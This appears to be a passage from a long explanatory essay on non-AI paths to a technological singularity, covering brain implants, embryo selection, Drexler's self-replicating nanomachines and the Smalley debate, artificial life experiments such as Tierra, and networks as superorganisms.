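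How far this is from Vinge's 100 bits per second depends on how one counts bits. If a word takes six characters including the space, 75 words per minute is 7.5 characters per second. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries only about one bit of information per character, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. That gives 7 or 8 bits per second, while counting the eight bits a computer might use to store each character gives 60. By the same two methods, ordinary conversation runs at about 16 or 128 bits per second, so Vinge's modest link for stroke patients was either far faster than talking or slightly slower.

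Cursor control avoids the ambiguity because researchers calculate the rate directly from how quickly and accurately a person selects targets. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that three patients in a 2017 Stanford study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. Card and colleagues measured 2.9, using electrodes in a speech area. In January 2026 Neuralink said that several of its participants had passed the 8 to 10 bits per second typical with a mouse, and that one had exceeded 10 in his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

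That is the clearest case of an implant exceeding a normal function, if the company's comparison is fair. But pointing at things 10% faster doesn't make anyone more intelligent, and people without paralysis can already use a mouse by hand. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second for its rival implant, but that figure is a benchmark of the device, and no patient has communicated at that speed. Paradromics (2026) announced that its first participant had chosen her own words in a live phone call with her grandchildren.

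Adding electrodes to a brain implant may not help people express themselves much faster. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes the signals that an implant can record, the brain states that software can recognise in them, and what a person actually means to express. Engineers can record many more signals, but the amount a person means to express may hardly increase, because people take time to decide what to say or do next. Jiang cites a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who found that typing, movement, memory and other tasks all run at around 10 bits per second if one counts only the choices that affect the outcome, such as which key to press but not how hard to press it. Zheng and Meister joke that typing through an implant with a huge number of channels might end up about as fast as making a phone call.

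Musk has forecast rates that exceed the record "by orders of magnitude". Such rates would help healthy people only if they had a stream of thought faster than their mouths and hands can express. Jiang accepts that this is possible, since every existing measurement comes from people using ordinary bodies, and calls the size of any such stream an empirical question. Much of the brain's activity also never reaches conscious choice. An implant could read some of it, but a word that is briefly active in someone's language system is not yet something they want to say.

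Vinge's million bits per second is the rate of a channel that sighted people already have. An implant that sends information into the optic nerve could replace a damaged eye or a screen, but it would not let a healthy brain take in more. Vinge recognized this and wrote that adding to the existing paths would be vastly harder. He suggested placing the electrodes while the brain is still forming, starting with animal embryos. Jiang doubts that anyone could download a physical skill. A pianist's skill depends on particular hands, muscles and years of correction, so copying the pattern in one pianist's brain into another person would not produce a second pianist. Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge would be easier.

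Brain interfaces have so far given patients a one-time gain. A patient who regains speech can do far more, including research, but restored speech doesn't make that person better than a healthy engineer at designing the next implant. For Yudkowsky's loop, in which enhanced people design better enhancements, an interface would have to improve memory or reasoning, and no trial described here was designed to do that. Uploading, which would replace the brain entirely, would be the most extreme form of amplification.

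### Biology

Embryo selection is the biological method closest to practical use. In vitro fertilisation usually produces several embryos. The clinic takes a few cells from each, and a laboratory reads the DNA. Software then combines thousands of genetic variants, each weakly associated with intelligence, into a polygenic score, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest score. Selection doesn't change any genes, so the child is one the couple could have had anyway.

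A simple model gives the expected gain in IQ points over picking an embryo at random:

gain = *k* × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

Here *k* is how many standard deviations the best embryo in a batch is above the batch's average. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten, and it grows slowly after that. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. *R*² is the share of IQ differences in the population that the score can predict from a person's own genes. The model halves *R*² because siblings vary genetically only half as much as unrelated people.

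| Embryos to choose from | Score predicts 5% | Score predicts 15% | Score predicts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 18.8 |

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could in principle raise IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points, and the best of a thousand about 24. These figures assume a genetic score that captures nearly all the ordinary genetic influence on IQ.

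In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting embryos with the polygenic scores then available would raise IQ by about 2.5 points. They also tested scores for height, which is easier to predict, in 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families. A couple choosing an embryo for IQ would face the same uncertainty, and the embryo would also have to survive the transfer and lead to a birth.

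Scores have improved since then, and companies have begun to sell them. *The Guardian* reported in October 2024 that the American company Heliospect was offering to screen embryos for IQ and claiming gains of more than six points. By the formula above, a gain that large from ten embryos is plausible only if the score uses people's own genes to predict about 15% of the differences in their IQ. Scores often appear to predict more than this in studies of unrelated people, because they also pick up the effects of the homes that parents provide. Embryos from the same parents would share a home, so that part of the prediction doesn't help parents choose between them.

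Shulman and Bostrom also considered a much stronger version. If scientists could make eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, they could breed several generations in the laboratory and select embryos in each one. Choosing the best of ten each time might add up to 65 IQ points over five generations and up to 130 over ten, although Shulman and Bostrom expected diminishing returns. The resulting person might well be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Nobody could do this in humans when they wrote, and it would be risky to trust a score so far outside the range of the people used to calculate it.

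Even in that version, the children have to grow up. A baby born from a selected embryo in 2026 will be ready to begin a research career around 2050, twenty years after the end of Vinge's window. Gene editing could introduce variants that neither parent carries, but an edited embryo would take just as long to become an adult. In his 2010 talk, Vinge said that biology "doesn't have legs" in this context.

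In principle, gains in human intelligence could compound, because more intelligent adults could find better ways to select or edit the next generation, and their children could inherit part of the gain. But each cycle takes about 25 years. If each training run took three months, AI companies could train a hundred successive generations of models in that time.

### A sinister elite

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be a clearly safer way to a singularity, but he thought that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have taught humans to treat competition as deadly, and amplified humans would keep those instincts, while a machine built from scratch might be much more benign. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) credits his friend Mike Gannis with a good case for this fear. Gannis added that if people were going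 to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

Vinge suggested two ways to reduce the danger. He thought governments should encourage public research on IA, since they can't reliably ban secret military work on it. He also thought as many people as possible should benefit, partly for fairness and partly because humanity as a whole is already wiser than any individual. AI assistants fit this second suggestion better than the other channels do, since a great many people can use the same one. Embryo selection fits it badly. Heliospect charged up to $50,000 for 100 embryos, so if the gains ever became large, the children of the rich would probably get them first.

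The argument for accepting the risk of intelligence amplification (IA) is that humans would be among their own successors. In 1993 this was the best outcome Vinge could imagine, because whatever injustice occurred would be "tempered by our knowledge of our roots". IA could also let researchers keep up with events near the runaway, and so keep some control over them. By 2010 he had noticed that many enthusiasts found IA comforting because people who were becoming smarter themselves might be able to follow the singularity as easily as earlier technological revolutions. Vinge agreed only if the change was gradual, and did not think a sudden, extreme form of IA would be especially safe.

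How reassuring intelligence amplification is depends on how much of the original person survives it. Vinge asked what fellow-feeling a vastly expanded mind could have for the one it started as. People who chose not to be enhanced would still depend on the goodwill of something far more capable than themselves, whether it began as a machine or a human.

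## Self-replicating nanotechnology: factories that copy themselves

A transition could also begin with better control of matter, even if nobody's mind improved. This version rests on the "assembler", which Drexler (1986) proposed in *Engines of Creation*. An assembler is a device, far too small to see, that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react when they collide in the right way. An assembler would instead hold a reactive molecule on the end of an arm and press it against the workpiece at a chosen spot, so that a bond forms only there. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the push of the arm would supply any extra energy the reaction needed. They also point out that Drexler never claimed assemblers could make everything that could exist, though critics often assume he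 did.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote the foreword to Drexler's book. He thought that once people could stack atoms like this, fifty years might bring more change than all the centuries since near-medieval times.

### Why self-copying matters

A single assembler would be almost useless. The chemist Richard Smalley, later Drexler's best-known critic, calculated in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine placing a billion atoms every second would need about 19 million years to make an ounce of anything.

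Drexler's answer was an assembler that builds assemblers. Freitas and Merkle reproduce his figures. The arms, the computer and the other parts come to less than 150 million atoms, which he rounded up to a billion to leave a wide margin for error. At a million atoms per second, the machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as fast as a bacterium. If only the original made copies, there would be 36 of them after ten hours. But each copy also makes copies, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds:

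number after ten hours = 2³⁶ ≈ 68.7 billion

At that point, they would together weigh about a milligram. Drexler calculated that they would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two days, if the chemicals they consume had not run out long before.

A car factory makes cars, and the industry expands only when somebody pays to build another factory. If factories can copy themselves, production capacity doubles with each round of copying, and the time a copy takes determines how fast capacity grows. John von Neumann showed in the 1940s that self-copying involves no logical paradox. The machine first follows its instructions to build a new machine, then copies the instructions into it without interpreting them.

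### What stops the arithmetic

The first limit on self-replication is feedstock. Freitas and Merkle describe replicators that sit in a special chemical bath, which supplies their fuel and raw materials. By Drexler's figures, a kilogram of usable chemicals would last one replicator and its descendants about fifteen and a half hours. A million kilograms would last only five and a half hours longer, because the extra supply allows just 20 more doublings.

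Machines also wear out, or their owners give them other work. Freitas and Merkle consider it unrealistic to assume that replicators last forever. Wear slows the growth but doesn't necessarily end it. If each of Drexler's replicators broke down after making two copies, there would be about 39 million after ten hours instead of 68 billion, but the number would still be growing exponentially.

Copying could also be much slower than Drexler assumed. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall estimates that his simple system would need 100 billion steps, or about 28 hours, to copy itself. Hall later led the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded. Sixty doublings of his system, enough for the machines to make things of visible size, would take 69 days. That is a hundred times slower than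 Drexler's rate, but still very fast for an industry.

Nobody knows whether a compact design exists. Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, notes that even bacteria depend on a food web of other organisms. He suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly, and that a replicator probably has to give up speed to live on simple ingredients. He also raises the possibility that no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms can copy itself in practice. Drexler's estimate of how long a machine of a given size would take to copy itself assumes that such a machine is possible.

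The best-known fear about replicators is that some might escape and feed on living things, which Drexler called the "grey goo" problem. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) asked how fast this "ecophagy", or eating of the environment, could happen. He considered limits such as how quickly replicators could spread, what chemical elements and energy they would need, how well ecosystems would resist them, and how ready people were to stop them. He also considered waste heat, assuming that replicators would use about 100 megajoules for every kilogram of matter they converted. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere.

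A rough calculation supports him. The dry weight of all living things is about a trillion tonnes, so converting it would release about 10²³ joules. Spread over 20 months, that is nearly 2,000 terawatts, about a hundred times humanity's present energy use. This would heat each square metre of the Earth's surface about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would. Faster replicators would run hotter and be easier to notice, so Freitas concluded that people who kept watch would have time to respond. His analysis rules out an overnight catastrophe but not a slow one that people fail to stop. He recommended a moratorium on building self-replicating machines that can forage for themselves.

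### Writers who called it a singularity

Hall's 2010 magazine article *Singularity: Nanotech or AI?* presents nanotechnology and AI as candidates for the same transition. He gives his reason in an earlier essay, *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, where he argues that a revolution needs "autogeny", meaning technology that can produce more of itself. A satellite navigation unit would have astonished AI researchers in the 1960s, but owning one doesn't help anybody build the next AI device. Similarly, most products sold as nanotechnology are useful but don't help anyone make better nanotechnology. Once a technology feeds back into its own production, Hall expects almost everything to change as fast as computer chips have.

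An unsigned post from the institute, Foresight Institute's *What Foresight is about*, puts numbers on this. It describes the singularity as the extension of the information revolution to most physical and intellectual work, with economic growth rising from about 5% a year to between 70% and 100%. For that, the post estimates, a nanofactory would have to copy itself only once every year and a half. (That actually gives 59%. Growth of 70% needs a copy about every 16 months.)

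| Estimate | Time to make one copy | Time to multiply a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's replicator | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Hall's simple system | 28 hours | 12 days |
| Foresight Institute's nanofactory | 18 months | 15 years |

The nanofactory in the last row takes about 47,000 times as long to copy itself as Drexler's replicator. The economic argument can therefore hold even if nearly every objection about speed is right, but only if the copying is complete. If each new factory requires a rare material, a licence or a year of an expert's time, growth will slow to the rate at which people can supply those things.

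The factories don't have to be microscopic. The forum essay *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that ordinary robot factories that could build more of themselves without human help would have much the same consequences. Hall also lists robots that build robots among his candidates. Davidson and colleagues describe essentially the same process as a "full-stack" explosion, except that in their account AI has already taken over the research.

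In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, Hall imagines nanotechnology that could replace everything Americans have built, from roads to machinery, in a week. Works in Progress calculates that this would produce about four quadrillion dollars of output a year, around 160 times the present American economy. Whether such wealth would count as a singularity without any greater minds depends on the definition.

Marc Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", published in *Analog* in 1989, is an early fictional treatment of the idea. A character credits the singularity to Vinge but describes it as a time when technology changes so quickly that trying to keep up overwhelms people, a definition that doesn't mention superior minds. The heroine at first wants nothing to do with such a future, but she accepts one improvement after another, starting with a pill that repairs her back. Leveau-Vallier (2016) notes in *The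 Gentle Seduction* that each worry fades once she has tried the thing she feared. By the end, nanotechnology has expanded her mind enormously. Stiegler's singularity therefore begins with control of matter but ends as intelligence amplification, so it would meet Vinge's test.

Drexler expected advances in AI to accompany assemblers. In a chapter of *Engines of Creation* on thinking machines, he predicts automated engineering, in which software designs hardware, whether or not the software resembles a human mind. Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* recounts that he expected such software to design molecular systems too complex for human engineers. Assemblers could in turn build much faster computers to run the software. A HuffPost article, by contrast, predicts that people will need superhuman AI before they can develop self-replicating nanobots, so it calls the nanobots the "second technological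 singularity". Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute, also thought that smarter-than-human intelligence might be the most direct route to nanofactories.

### Drexler against Smalley

Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In his 2001 article, he argued that assemblers could not work for two reasons. The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that an arm would need many "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction, and since fingers are made of atoms too, they would not all fit in such a small space. The second, the sticky fingers problem, was that an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

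Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the full exchange of four letters. Drexler's best argument was that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in cells, already do precise chemistry without gripping single atoms.

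Smalley accepted the comparison but argued that it counted against Drexler. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and nothing that works in water can make steel, a silicon crystal or most of the other materials of modern technology. If Drexler had in mind a chemistry with an enzyme's precision but no water, chemists had been missing it for centuries. Smalley overstated enzymes' need for water, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents, but those enzymes don't make steel either.

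Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together in a vacuum, which would prevent most side reactions because the wrong molecules would never meet. If a step gave the wrong product, engineers could change the positions or the ingredients, or build something else.

Smalley's strongest reply was about this freedom to choose. Pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, he wrote, but usually not the one you want, because that requires many atoms to move along a particular path at once. An enzyme surrounds the molecules and guides them along this path, whereas a simple arm can only push and twist. He suspected that the reactions a mechanical arm could carry out reliably would make "a very, very short list".

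Only experiments can settle whether self-replicating nanomachines can be built. In 2003 a Japanese team used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another back, using only mechanical force. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published computer calculations for a set of nine tool tips that could together build diamond and make more tips. Nobody has demonstrated the whole set in a laboratory. A 2004 article in The New Atlantis said that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. That was a fair point against Smalley's claim that such machines are impossible, but Drexler's design may still fail when somebody tries to build it.

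Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* discusses a 2008 article by the physicist Richard Jones, who thought Drexler was copying the wrong kind of machine. At the molecular scale, heat constantly shakes everything and surfaces stick together. Rigid gears and bearings have to resist both effects, while the proteins that make up the soft machines inside cells use them to fold and join up. Powerful nanotechnology would still be possible under Jones's argument, but it would look more like biology than like a tiny car factory.

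Drexler had asked for an independent review, and the US National Research Council provided one in 2006. *A Matter of Size* concluded that people could calculate the performance of molecular manufacturing systems in theory, but nobody could yet reliably predict their speed, error rates, efficiency or range of possible reactions, or say which line of research would lead to them. The report didn't declare such systems impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experimental demonstrations. Its findings support neither Smalley's certainty that assemblers can't work nor Drexler's confidence that the physics was settled and only engineering remained.

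### Desktop factories

Drexler had already dropped the free-roaming replicator from his plans. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need it. A free-roaming replicator has to carry its own computer, power supply, chemical plant and complete set of tools, and the instructions for making them all. A factory can divide the work among simple machines that are bolted in place and useless on their own. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler called systems without self-replicating machines simpler and more efficient, and complained that the panic had distracted people from more serious questions.

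*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, which Phoenix had published the year before, describes production modules that each contain several thousand tiny fabricators, with larger machinery joining their output into progressively larger blocks. Drexler calls this convergent assembly. Freitas and Merkle quote him explaining that if robots built a car from a thousand pieces, and smaller robots built each piece from a thousand smaller ones, ten such levels would be enough to get from molecules to the car. The arithmetic works, since ten levels allow for 10³⁰ pieces and a car contains roughly 10²⁸ atoms.

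The revised factory would be about as unlikely as a printer to replicate out of control. Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, imagines a household version that runs on piped acetylene or propane, so turning off the gas would stop it. But Phoenix designed his nanofactory to be able to build another when its owner told it to, which is why "exponential" remains in the title of the 2004 paper. The economic case for a singularity depends on this doubling, which the revision keeps even though the machine no longer acts independently.

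It also changes the main danger. Phoenix and Drexler thought that grey goo could come only from a deliberate and difficult project, not from a factory accident. They worried more that people would use the factories to make huge numbers of ordinary weapons that couldn't copy themselves.

### Where molecular manufacturing stands

As of late 2026, nobody has built an assembler or a nanofactory. Kurzweil (2003) predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. Hall expected the feedback loop to close in AI during the 2010s and in nanotechnology during the 2020s. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4* gave a more cautious guess of 2030 or even 2040 for early nanomachinery, because nobody was paying for a large, focused effort.

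Part of the trouble was the word "nanotechnology", which came to mean fine powders, coatings and small electronic parts after the United States began a large National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001. Drexler began using other names. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2015), he used "atomically precise manufacturing" for arrays of tiny devices that guide reactive molecules. He also distinguished what he had described in *Engines of Creation* from the more technical proposals in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*.

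Researchers can now place atoms precisely on a few surfaces. An Australian group makes experimental quantum computers by using the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, then letting phosphorus atoms settle into the gaps. In 2025 the group reported a processor made this way with eleven qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The method is atomically precise, but it works with very few elements, produces one small pattern at a time, places far fewer than a million atoms a second and can't build the microscope it uses.

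Protein design has advanced much faster, thanks to AI. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that don't exist in nature. His laboratory's method starts with a random cloud of points. One AI model gradually turns the cloud into a plausible protein shape, another chooses a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a third checks that the chain is likely to fold correctly before anyone makes the protein. In 2022 the laboratory reported protein axles and rotors that fit together, though no motor turned them. In 2025 it reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a multistep reaction.

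Both sides of the old argument can cite these machines as support. They are soft, work in water and look like the enzymes that Smalley said an assembler would need. But Drexler had proposed starting with protein engineering in 1981, and his 2003 letter describes building molecular machines in liquid, using them to gain some control over where reactions happen, and then using that control to build better machines. AI has made the first stage much easier. Nobody has yet shown the step Smalley doubted, from proteins in water to machines that make hard materials.

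Drexler now writes mostly about AI. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes advanced AI as a collection of services that automate research and engineering, including the development of better AI, without a single machine mind in charge. In his newsletter *AI Prospects*, he has argued that AI-based protein design has removed a major obstacle to molecular manufacturing. If he is right, automated engineering will arrive well before assemblers, though in 1986 he expected the two to come together.

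## Artificial life and networks: a singularity nobody designs

Drexler's assemblers would make exact copies of an engineer's design. If a self-copying machine instead sometimes passes on changes, and some changed copies do better than others, its descendants can evolve into something nobody designed. Some writers expect a singularity to begin this way, with a new kind of life. Others expect people and computers to join into a larger organism.

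### A machine that carries its own description

Von Neumann also studied what a self-copying machine would need in order to evolve. A machine that builds its offspring from a description has to give the offspring a description too. But a description that included itself would need another description inside it, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by having the machine use its description twice, first to build and then to copy. In the design that *From Idea to Reality* explains, a building unit follows a description on a tape, a copying unit duplicates the description, and a control unit coordinates the other two. If the tape describes these three units, the machine reproduces. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, as instructions for making proteins and as a text to duplicate, although von Neumann had his design before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

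Von Neumann first imagined a machine with arms, surrounded by spare parts. At Ulam's suggestion, he then moved the design to a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change state according to the states of their neighbours. Pesavento, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, describes a version that runs on a computer.

As *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains, there are simpler ways to make something copy itself, but von Neumann wanted machines that could inherit changes. If one mark on the tape changes, the building unit makes a different machine, and the copying unit passes the altered tape to all of that machine's descendants. He thought machines needed a certain minimum complexity to evolve in this way.

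### Evolution with foresight

Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, predicted in *Artificial Life* (1990) that organisms designed by humans would emerge within fifty to a hundred years and then evolve into something else. They thought this would probably be the most significant event since humans emerged, mainly because they expected the new organisms to evolve so fast.

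In natural selection, changes are random and parents pass on only their genes, so whatever an animal learns dies with it unless others copy it. The French naturalist Lamarck wrongly believed that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring, but Farmer and Belin pointed out that culture does pass on acquired changes. People invent things on purpose and teach them to their children, which is how humans got to the Moon within perhaps 50,000 years of acquiring language. Artificial organisms could change their bodies in the same way. In Farmer and Belin's example, a giraffe realises that a longer neck would be useful and does the genetic engineering itself. Humans would edit the organisms' genomes at first, much as carmakers revise blueprints, and the organisms would later do the editing themselves.

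Directed change is faster because it avoids most of the failed guesses, but only if the editor can predict what an edit will do. Farmer and Belin called this ability the real limiting factor for carbon-based life, because genes affect one another. With directed change, somebody would deliberately design each new organism, and only the overall course of evolution would be undesigned. The process would then closely resemble Good's intelligence explosion, except that the organisms might compete with humans from the start.

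A modern program comes close to the self-editing giraffe. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of AI coding agents. It repeatedly picks one, has it modify its own code, tests the result and keeps any new agent that can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a test of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. But the language model inside the agents stayed the same, and the agents could not change the procedure that chose which agents to modify and maintained the archive.

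### Tierra

Farmer and Belin thought the central problem in artificial life was making self-copying patterns robust enough to evolve. Almost any random change to an ordinary computer program breaks it. The ecologist Thomas Ray tackled this problem with Tierra, a simulated computer with a language of only 32 instructions. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) says he hoped to set off a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than half a billion years ago.

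Ray put a single 80-instruction program into Tierra's memory that could only copy itself. Computing time served as energy and memory as living space. The system introduced random errors, and when memory filled up, it removed programs, starting with those that were old or made many mistakes. Programs could not overwrite one another, but they could run one another's code. The following kinds of program evolved from the first one.

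| Program | Instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Ran its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copied itself and kept the first parasites out |
| New parasite | 51 | Got around the resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Took over parasites' computing time to copy itself |
| Social program | 61 | Copied itself only when next to similar programs |
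| Cheat | 27 | Sat between social programs and took over their computing time |

An error in a single bit could produce the first parasite. It made the marker for the copying routine match the one for the end of the program, so the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those instructions. Its offspring had no copying routine, but they could use a neighbour's.

Ray concluded that it was "rather easy to create life". He also had reason to expect each adaptation to prompt others, because every new way of exploiting other programs gives those programs a new problem to adapt to. This happened several times in Tierra, but the novelty then levelled off. In long runs, programs of about 80 instructions dominated for up to 1.4 billion computing steps. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within a million or two steps. After that, Ray never saw the programs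 in a community change substantially in size again, although two communities died out.

*Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports that researchers think Tierra and its successor Avida quickly exhaust the possibilities of a fairly simple environment. Ray, who created Tierra, had defined life as anything that copies itself and can keep evolving without limit. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* points out that his own creatures therefore don't meet his definition.

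### The search for evolution that doesn't stop

Researchers call the missing property open-ended evolution. In biology, it has produced perhaps a trillion species of microbe alone. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) found no single test for it and divided it into four kinds, according to what a system keeps producing: interesting new entities and interactions, better ways of evolving, larger wholes made from formerly separate individuals, and new meanings. It is hard to define which new entities are interesting. One simple model in their survey produces new entities endlessly, but they are all statistically alike. Researchers also have to decide in advance what to count, and an inventive system might produce something they hadn't thought of counting.

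Digital evolution has since made progress on some of this. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs and no built-in way to reproduce. Pairs of programs ran as one, and occasionally the combined code happened to copy one program over the other. Programs that correctly calculated a given formula got more chances to pair up. The first successful copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Later copiers needed only a few bytes, which left room for calculation.

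The researchers divided the population into 32 groups, each with its own formula. When about one pairing in twenty drew a partner from the whole population, solutions to easy problems led to solutions to harder ones. Populations 32 times larger, each working on one problem in isolation, solved at most 15 of the 32, all of them easy. But programs solved more of the harder problems when the researchers supplied the copying, so evolving reproduction from nothing was no advantage there. The 32-byte limit also restricted what could evolve.

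*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews models without that kind of limit. A formula gives every pattern, whatever its size, an arbitrary but fixed score, and patterns with higher scores replace those with lower ones. A larger pattern is always possible, and in some versions the patterns keep adapting and growing. This shows that evolution in a computer doesn't have to stall, but the patterns' size serves no purpose except to help them replace other patterns.

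Evolution can also improve programs while making them more alike. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another. Each new program had to beat all the earlier champions. A program evolved against a single opponent beat only about 28% of human-designed ones. Over more rounds, the programs improved against a wider range of opponents, but separate runs also converged on similar behaviour, whereas a Cambrian explosion would have required them to diverge.

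Biologists have also made progress with real cells. In 2016, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported a bacterium with only 473 genes. A later experiment showed that a close relative could still evolve. Within 2,000 generations, it regained the fitness it had lost when researchers stripped down its genome. *This synthetic cell is a ‘meaningful’ step towards building life from scratch* (Henderson, 2026) describes SpudCell, which a University of Minnesota team assembled from non-living chemicals. It grows, copies its genome and divides, and its variants compete.

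*Did scientists just create synthetic life?* (Youmshajekian, 2026) reports that SpudCell needs a lot of outside help and breaks down after about five generations. The cause may be the ribosome, which builds the cell's proteins. In von Neumann's terms, the building unit would be failing rather than the tape. Five generations leave little time to evolve, and neither cell can redesign itself in the way Farmer and Belin imagined.

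### Networks that wake up

Vinge suggested in 1993 that large networks and their users might wake up, which wouldn't require a new kind of organism to evolve from scratch. Vinge (2005) listed two possibilities: the internet becoming alive and intelligent, and the success of "fine-grained distributed systems". By 2010 he was calling the second one "Digital Gaia", after the idea that life on Earth regulates the planet as if it were one organism. Tiny networked sensors, processors and devices that can act on their surroundings would be everywhere, including inside people and everything they make. Vinge considered this a clear and credible path to the singularity. He told journalists who compared the singularity to a religious apocalypse that Digital Gaia was more like animism, the belief that spirits live in ordinary things.

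In the same talk, Vinge said that the Cambrian explosion might be a better precedent for the singularity than the rise of humans, which he had previously favoured. Many kinds of mind might appear within decades, unless the first ones blocked the rest. He also asked what the unit of natural selection would be in such a world. It could be a device, a program or a whole network, and the answer affects whether the parts would compete or cooperate.

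Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-born physicist and computer scientist, had a more general theory of how parts become wholes. In a metasystem transition, separate systems come under a new level of control. Sandberg gives multicellular life and societies as examples. The new control is rudimentary at first and mainly coordinates the parts, but the parts gradually specialise and come to depend on the whole. A singularity would be the next transition in the series Turchin described in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), in which reflexes control movement, learning controls reflexes, thought controls learning and culture controls thought.

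Francis Heylighen, a Belgian systems theorist, expects that rung to be a global superorganism made of people and their technology. He argues that competition for limited resources favours doing more with less, so moving goods and information takes fewer resources. People also coordinate through traces they leave in a shared medium, as ants do with scent trails and Wikipedia editors with unfinished articles. A good solution spreads through the medium, and some solutions improve the medium, so later ones spread faster. Kevin Kelly's technium is a related idea, but it treats technology itself as the evolving system.

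Biology supports the idea that individuals can merge into larger wholes, but not that they must. Packard and colleagues note that John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, the biologists who made such transitions famous, thought that past transitions could easily not have happened and that there may be no more. In those transitions, the parts lost the ability to reproduce independently, as a liver cell has. People depend heavily on networks but can still have children without them.

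### A mind or a tool?

Even a superorganism might not have a mind, since plants are organisms and don't have one. The only standard Vinge stated for the internet was "unquestioned life and intelligence", which depends on people agreeing rather than on measurement. Ray tested for emergence by checking whether a system had stopped behaving as its observers' model predicted. That test is too weak to identify a mind, because a stock-market crash would pass it.

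Better evidence would be a goal that nobody had given the network. No driver wants a traffic jam, but a jam isn't a goal of the traffic, because nothing in the traffic works to recreate it after the police clear it. It would be hard to call a network just a tool if it kept steering towards something that none of its users, owners or programmers had asked for, and found new routes when people blocked the old ones. The exception would be if the goal belonged to a single program inside the network. To rule that out, researchers could cut the connections and see whether the behaviour disappeared while every part still worked.

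Broad problem-solving ability would also count. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues found that small groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, and that the members' average intelligence only weakly predicted how well a group did. Researchers could look for a similar general ability in networks. But companies might pass this test, and perhaps the test about goals as well. Researchers would then need either a stricter test that excludes companies or, if they accept that companies have minds, an explanation of what a global network would add.

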